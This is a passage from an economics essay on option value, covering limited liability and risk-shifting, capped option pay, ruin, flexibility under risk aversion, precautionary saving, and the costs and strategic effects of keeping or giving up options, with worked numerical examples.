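### Shareholders and lenders

Suppose a firm's assets are equally likely to be worth 90 or 110 in a year, when it will owe its lenders 100. If the assets are worth 110, the shareholders repay the debt and keep 10. If the assets are worth 90, the shareholders let the lenders take the firm, and limited liability means they owe nothing more. The shareholders therefore hold a call option on the firm's assets with a strike of 100 and an average payoff of 5. The lenders get 100 or 90, an average of 95.

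| Value of the firm's assets, with equal chances | Shareholders' average | Lenders' average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 110 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 70 or 130 | 15 | 85 | 100 |
| 60 or 130 | 15 | 80 | 95 |

When the spread widens to 70 or 130, the shareholders gain 10 and the lenders lose 10. Black and Scholes had argued that their formula could value the shares of an indebted firm, and Merton (1974), in *On the Pricing of Corporate Debt*, used the same idea to price the debt itself. As *The Parameter Sensitivities of a Jump-diffusion Process in Basic Credit Risk Analysis* (2021) explains, the lenders' position equals a risk-free bond minus a put. In effect, they have sold the shareholders the right to hand over the firm instead of paying 100. (Traders adopted the options formula within two years, but according to *Model Mind* (2025), a profile of Merton, the debt model took much longer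 to find broad practical use.)

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) is partly about what happens if the owner of a firm borrows first and chooses a project afterwards. The project in the table's last row is riskier than the first and has a lower average value, 95. The owner will still choose it, because it raises the average value of the shares from 5 to 15. The lenders lose 15, of which 10 goes to the owner and 5 is the drop in the project's average value. Jensen and Meckling compare the owner to someone playing poker with mostly borrowed money. They think this is one reason nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in $10,000.

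Lenders who expect the switch will pay only 80 for the debt. The owner then has 80 in cash and shares worth 15, a total of 95. An owner who could guarantee the safer project would have 95 in cash and shares worth 5, a total of 100. The freedom to choose later therefore costs the owner 5, so it is worth paying up to 5 to give it up. A binding guarantee that costs 3 would leave the owner with 97. A clause in the loan agreement that lets the lenders check on the project at a cost of 2 would leave the owner with 98, so the owner should prefer the clause. Such clauses can't remove the problem entirely, because a contract that covered every decision would practically require the lenders to run the firm.

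### Holding both kinds of position

An agent can be in the position of both the shareholders and the lenders at the same time. Someone with a binding agreement to buy a share at 100 in effect holds a call and has sold a put. A wider spread of prices raises the value of the call and the expected loss on the put by the same amount, so the agreement is worth 0 on average at every spread.

A less predictable local economy might make it more valuable for the woman with her savings in the bank to choose her home later. But if she had guaranteed her brother's business loan, that unpredictability would also raise the amount she could expect to owe his bank.

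Dashmiz and Ghoddusi (2019), in *Volatility and Option Prices*, show how to analyse such mixtures. The owner of a payoff in effect holds calls with strikes at the prices where its graph bends upwards, and has sold calls with strikes where it bends downwards. A convex payoff contains no sold calls, so its value never falls as volatility rises. If the payoff bends both ways, the effect of higher volatility depends on how sharp the bends are and how likely the price is to end up near each of them.

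Suppose a manager's bonus is the payoff of a call with a strike of 100, capped at 20. The cap is equivalent to selling a call with a strike of 120. For a log-normal price that starts at 100, with a year to expiry and no interest, the capped call is worth 5.8 at a volatility of 20%, 6.7 at 40%, 5.5 at 100% and 3.0 at 200%. A manager who cares only about the average bonus would therefore stop raising the firm's volatility at around 40%. With an uncapped call, the manager would always want more volatility. Dashmiz and Ghoddusi suggest using such caps to discourage excessive risk.

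When there is no interest, a simple rule shows how very high volatility affects a position made up of calls. The number of calls at each strike is multiplied by the square root of the strike, with sold calls counted as negative, and the results are added up. If the total is negative, the position eventually loses value as volatility rises. The capped bonus has a total of √100 − √120, or about −0.95. A manager who held two calls with a strike of 100 and had sold one with a strike of 120 would have a total of about 9, so more volatility would eventually help.

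### Ruin

Some losses destroy the position from which an agent makes its choices. Suppose an agent faces an uncertain quantity X, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation s. It keeps any gains and can refuse ordinary losses, but if X falls below −10 it also loses a position worth 50. Its expected value is

s n(0) − 50 N(−10/s).

The first term is the value of the right to refuse, about 0.40s, and the second is the expected loss from ruin.

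| Standard deviation | Value of the right to refuse | Chance of ruin | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | almost 0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.6% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 16% | −3.9 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 31% | −7.4 |
| 100 | 39.9 | 46% | 16.9 |

The expected value rises until the standard deviation reaches about 3.7, falls until about 21, and then rises again. At first, ruin is so many standard deviations away that it hardly matters. As the standard deviation increases, the chance of ruin grows much faster than the gains. But that chance cannot exceed one half, while the gains keep growing in proportion to the standard deviation, so they eventually outweigh the risk of ruin.

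The recovery in expected value depends on unlimited gains. If the agent can gain at most 20, its expected value at a standard deviation of 100 is about −13.8 instead of 16.9. The recovery may also be of little use to an agent that faces the gamble more than once. At a standard deviation of 10, an agent that took the same risk every year would have less than one chance in five of surviving for ten years.

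Ruin reverses the effect of volatility only if the loss is large enough. If the agent could limit its loss to 10 whenever X fell below −10, its expected value would be 2.4 at a standard deviation of 10 and would never fall as the standard deviation rose. Expected value would also never fall with any other fixed loss up to about 13.6. An agent exposed to ruin may therefore benefit more from a way to exit at a small loss than from having more options when things go well.

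An agent already heading for ruin can gain from taking more risk. If a firm has assets of 80 and must repay 100 tomorrow, its shares are worthless. If the owner bets half the assets on a coin toss, the firm will have 40 or 120, and the shares will be worth 10 on average. The lenders' average repayment falls from 80 to 70.

### Holders who dislike risk

A wider spread can also harm an agent whose payoff never falls below zero. A call with a strike of 60 pays 30 or 50 if the asset is worth 90 or 110, and 10 or 70 if the asset is worth 70 or 130. Both pairs of payoffs average 40, but a holder with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would value the narrower pair as highly as a sure 38.7 and the wider pair only as highly as a sure 26.5.

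If the strike lies within the range of possible prices, the right to refuse adds value and risk aversion takes some away. For example, a manager with logarithmic utility has 100 in savings and receives calls with a strike of 80 as pay. Each call pays 10 or 30 with the narrow spread and 0 or 50 with the wide one, so widening the spread raises the average payoff from 20 to 25. The table shows the sure payment the manager would accept in place of the calls.

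| Number of calls | Asset worth 90 or 110 | Asset worth 70 or 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.6 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 57.2 | 58.1 |
| 4 | 75.5 | 73.2 |
| 10 | 182.8 | 144.9 |

The manager prefers the riskier asset with up to three calls, but the safer one with four or more, because so much of the manager's wealth then depends on the asset. Each call is equally convex in every row.

Shareholders have often paid managers in options to encourage them to take more risks. Stephen Ross argued in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that options don't always have this effect, and that no pay schedule makes every manager who maximizes expected utility more willing to take risks. A convex schedule encourages risk-taking, but it can also tie the manager's wealth more closely to the share price, which discourages it. It also changes the manager's overall wealth, which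 can change their tolerance for risk.

Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, modeled a risk-averse manager who owns a call option on assets and can keep adjusting their riskiness. As the assets approach zero, the manager has little left to lose and chooses ever higher volatility. At other times the manager may choose less volatility than when investing their own money, and giving the manager more options reduces it further. *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe* describes the evidence on real executives as mixed. Several of the studies it cites, however, found that firms' share prices became more volatile when managers were paid with more options.

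A related belief is that flexible agents will accept more risk because they can change course if things go badly. In *Investment Flexibility and the Acceptance of Risk*, Gollier, Lindsey and Zeckhauser (1997) tested this by comparing two investors who each make two decisions. The flexible investor sees the result of the first investment before making the second, while the rigid investor has to fix both at the start.

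They proved that the belief is correct if the first choice is between a risky project and a certain one. Flexibility adds nothing after the certain project, because there is nothing to learn, but it may help after the risky one and cannot hurt. The flexible investor will therefore take the risky project whenever the rigid one would.

The belief can be wrong if both first projects are risky, as a slight change to their example shows. Two investors have logarithmic utility. The safer first project leaves an investor with 1 or 3, with equal chances. The riskier project replaces the 3 with a coin toss for 2 or 4.6. After either project, the investor can make a bet that wins 2 or loses 1 with equal chances.

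- The rigid investor has to accept or decline the bet in advance. Accepting would mean betting everything after a bad first result, so the investor declines. The riskier first project is then better, because a coin toss between 2 and 4.6 is worth a sure 3.03.
- The flexible investor will bet only after a good first result. With that bet still to come, the investor is less willing to take a risk beforehand. A good result is worth a sure 3.16 with the safer project and 3.12 with the riskier one, so the flexible investor chooses the safer project.

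If investors can choose how much to put into a risky asset, whether flexibility can reduce that amount depends on their relative risk aversion. Gollier and colleagues assumed that relative risk aversion stays constant as wealth changes. They proved that flexibility never reduces the amount invested if relative risk aversion is 1 or less, but that for any value above 1, it does in some cases. For example, if an asset has a 40% chance of losing 10% and a 60% chance of gaining 1,000%, a rigid investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 puts in 17.1% of their wealth, while a flexible one puts in 16.8%.

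The flexible investor is never worse off. In another example, investors have logarithmic utility and an asset is equally likely to become worthless or triple in value. Over two years, flexibility is worth as much to these investors as an extra 0.28 percentage points of safe interest a year. It is worth 1.83 points a year to investors with a relative risk aversion of one half, who put more into the asset and so have more to adjust.

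### Saving against a loss

People who are unsure of their future income often save more. This can be explained without an option, even though it looks as if uncertainty has made flexible power more valuable to them.

Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility earns 100 this year and expects to earn 100 next year. She earns no interest on savings, does not discount the future and will have spent everything by the end of next year. If next year's income is certain, she saves nothing. If it will be either 50 or 150 with equal probability, she saves 11.2.

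She has no choice to make next year, because she spends whatever she has. She saves because money is worth more to her when she is poor. With logarithmic utility, the value of an extra unit of spending is 1 divided by the amount she already spends. That value is 0.01 if she spends 100, but it averages 0.0133 if she is equally likely to spend 50 or 150. An extra unit next year is therefore a third more valuable when her income is uncertain.

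Jensen's inequality applies again, but to her marginal utility, the value of one more unit, instead of her total utility. Her utility is a concave function of her spending, so the wider spread makes her worse off. Her marginal utility is a convex function of her spending, so the same spread makes extra money more valuable to her on average. After she adjusts her savings, the uncertain income is as good for her as a certain 93.9 a year.

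Economists call this precautionary saving. According to *Do Non-Prudent Consumers Ever Engage in Precautionary Saving?* (Ventura and Horioka, 2025), Hayne Leland showed in 1968 that when income varies around a fixed average, risk aversion leads to precautionary saving only if marginal utility is also convex. Miles Kimball named this property prudence in 1990 and measured it by −u‴/u″, the third derivative of the utility function divided by the second, with the sign reversed. Someone with quadratic utility dislikes risk, but her marginal utility is a straight line, so if her income could be 50 or 150, she would save no more than if she were sure of the average.

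Ventura and Horioka point out that many risks, such as unemployment and illness, can only lower a person's income. They prove that a risk-averse person will save in response to such a risk even without prudence. In their example, a person with quadratic utility saves 5 when she earns 20 this year and has equal chances of earning 20 or nothing next year.

But she would also save 5 if she were certain to earn 10 next year, so she is responding only to the fall in her average income. A person with logarithmic utility would also save 5 if she were certain to earn 10, but she would save 7.8 if she might earn 20 or nothing, and only the extra 2.8 is a response to the spread.

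People's saving can also overstate how much uncertainty harms them. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* shows that the precautionary motive is stronger than risk aversion for anyone whose absolute risk aversion falls as she gets richer, as it does with logarithmic utility. The woman who may earn 50 or 150 next year saves as much as if she were certain to earn 77.5, which is 22.5 less than her average income. Yet she would give up only about 12 of that average income to be rid of the risk.

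### Telling insurance from option value

Both mechanisms can make an agent want more resources when its future is less certain, but we can distinguish them by offering a fair contract that replaces the uncertain quantity with its average. The woman with the uncertain income would accept a guaranteed 100 and stop saving. The nurse from the first section, whose move would be worth 90 or 110 to her, should refuse a contract that made it worth 100 in either case. The contract would lower the value of her menu from 105 to 100, because she can already avoid the bad outcome by staying where she is.

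Another test is to remove the later choice. If the nurse has to commit before visiting the city, her uncertainty about it no longer gives her a reason to keep her options open. The woman with the uncertain income still saves just as much, because her savings were not meant to give her a choice.

Precautionary saving and the pursuit of option value also favour different kinds of resources. A precautionary saver wants whatever will be most valuable in the bad outcome. Fire insurance pays out only after a fire, and a cellar full of tinned food is useful mainly in a shortage, so neither gives a person many more options. An agent seeking option value wants something it can use in many ways, including in good outcomes. Money serves both purposes, so we can infer little about people's motives from their bank balances.

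Precautionary saving may be large. Ventura and Horioka cite a study by Skinner that attributed 56% of household saving in the United States to uncertain income, and one by Dardanoni that put the British figure above 60%, although economists disagree on the size of the effect. Evidence that people accumulate more money when they are uncertain therefore does not show that uncertainty makes their options more valuable, because they might be saving more only because they have more to fear.

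The same caution applies to artificial or imaginary agents that maximize expected utility. If an agent's utility is a straight-line function of its resources, it has no precautionary motive, but it can still gain from choosing later. If its utility is strongly curved, it may respond to uncertainty by gathering resources, even though it would give up some resources to avoid that uncertainty.

### Upkeep, opposition and commitment

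The holder of a call option pays once, but an agent may have to keep paying for its flexibility. A person who rents while deciding where to buy a home pays every month, and an army costs money even if it never fights.

Suppose an agent is indifferent between two actions today and will gradually learn which is better. If news arrives at a steady rate, the spread of its future estimates grows with the square root of time, as the standard deviation of a share's returns does. Let the standard deviation of the estimated difference between the actions be 10 after one year and 20 after four. The right to choose after T years is then worth about 4√T. If it costs 1 a year to keep both actions available, the net gain is

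4√T − T.

This is highest after four years, when it equals 4, and it is gone after sixteen. If the news is twice as informative, so that the standard deviation is 20 after one year, the best time to wait rises to sixteen years and the net gain to 16. Uncertainty that resolves quickly can therefore justify a great deal of upkeep. If the agent will learn nothing, every payment is wasted. (An agent that can decide as soon as the answer is clear enough will do better than one that fixes the date in advance.)

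Power can also provoke opposition. Buying a call on a company's shares rarely gives anyone a reason to attack the buyer, but an agent that gathers power may alarm others who do not know how it will use that power. Like the firm's lenders, they may have little to gain if things go well and much to lose if they go badly. Suppose a neighbour would lose 40 if a newly powerful agent turned hostile and would gain nothing if it stayed friendly. If the chance of hostility rises from 10% to 30%, the neighbour's expected loss rises from 4 to 12, and the neighbour would give up more to keep the agent weak.

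Uncertainty about an agent's future goals can thus make flexible power more valuable to the agent and more threatening to everyone else. Not every increase in uncertainty has this effect. If the neighbour wonders only whether the agent will take up painting or music, a wider range of possible tastes is harmless. But where hostile goals are possible, the agent may do better to accept limits on its power, as the firm's owner did by letting the lenders monitor the project.

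Opponents can fear an agent's flexibility, but they can also exploit it. Odysseus and the Russian nobleman tied their own hands to control their later selves, but in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can gain by tying their hands against someone else. In one example, a buyer wants to convince the seller of a house that he will pay no more than $16,000, although the house is worth $20,000 to him. He can make this true by placing an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more. Any higher price would then cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather accept $16,000 than lose the sale, the buyer gets the house at that price.

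The buyer gains from the bet, even though it only removes an attractive option from his menu, because the seller asks for more when she knows that he can back down. Losing an option cannot help the diner in Kreps's theory, where the diner's menu has no effect on what anyone else does.

The buyer has less reason to make the bet if he is unsure what price the seller can accept. Suppose that without the bet they would agree on $18,000, leaving him $2,000 better off. With the bet, he gains $4,000 if she can accept $16,000, but nothing if she cannot go below $17,000. If he thinks there is a probability q that she cannot go below $17,000, the bet is worth $4,000 × (1 − q) to him, so he should make it only if q is below one half. The seller may also have bet that she will never accept less than $18,000. If neither knew about the other's bet in time, neither can back down, and there will be no sale.
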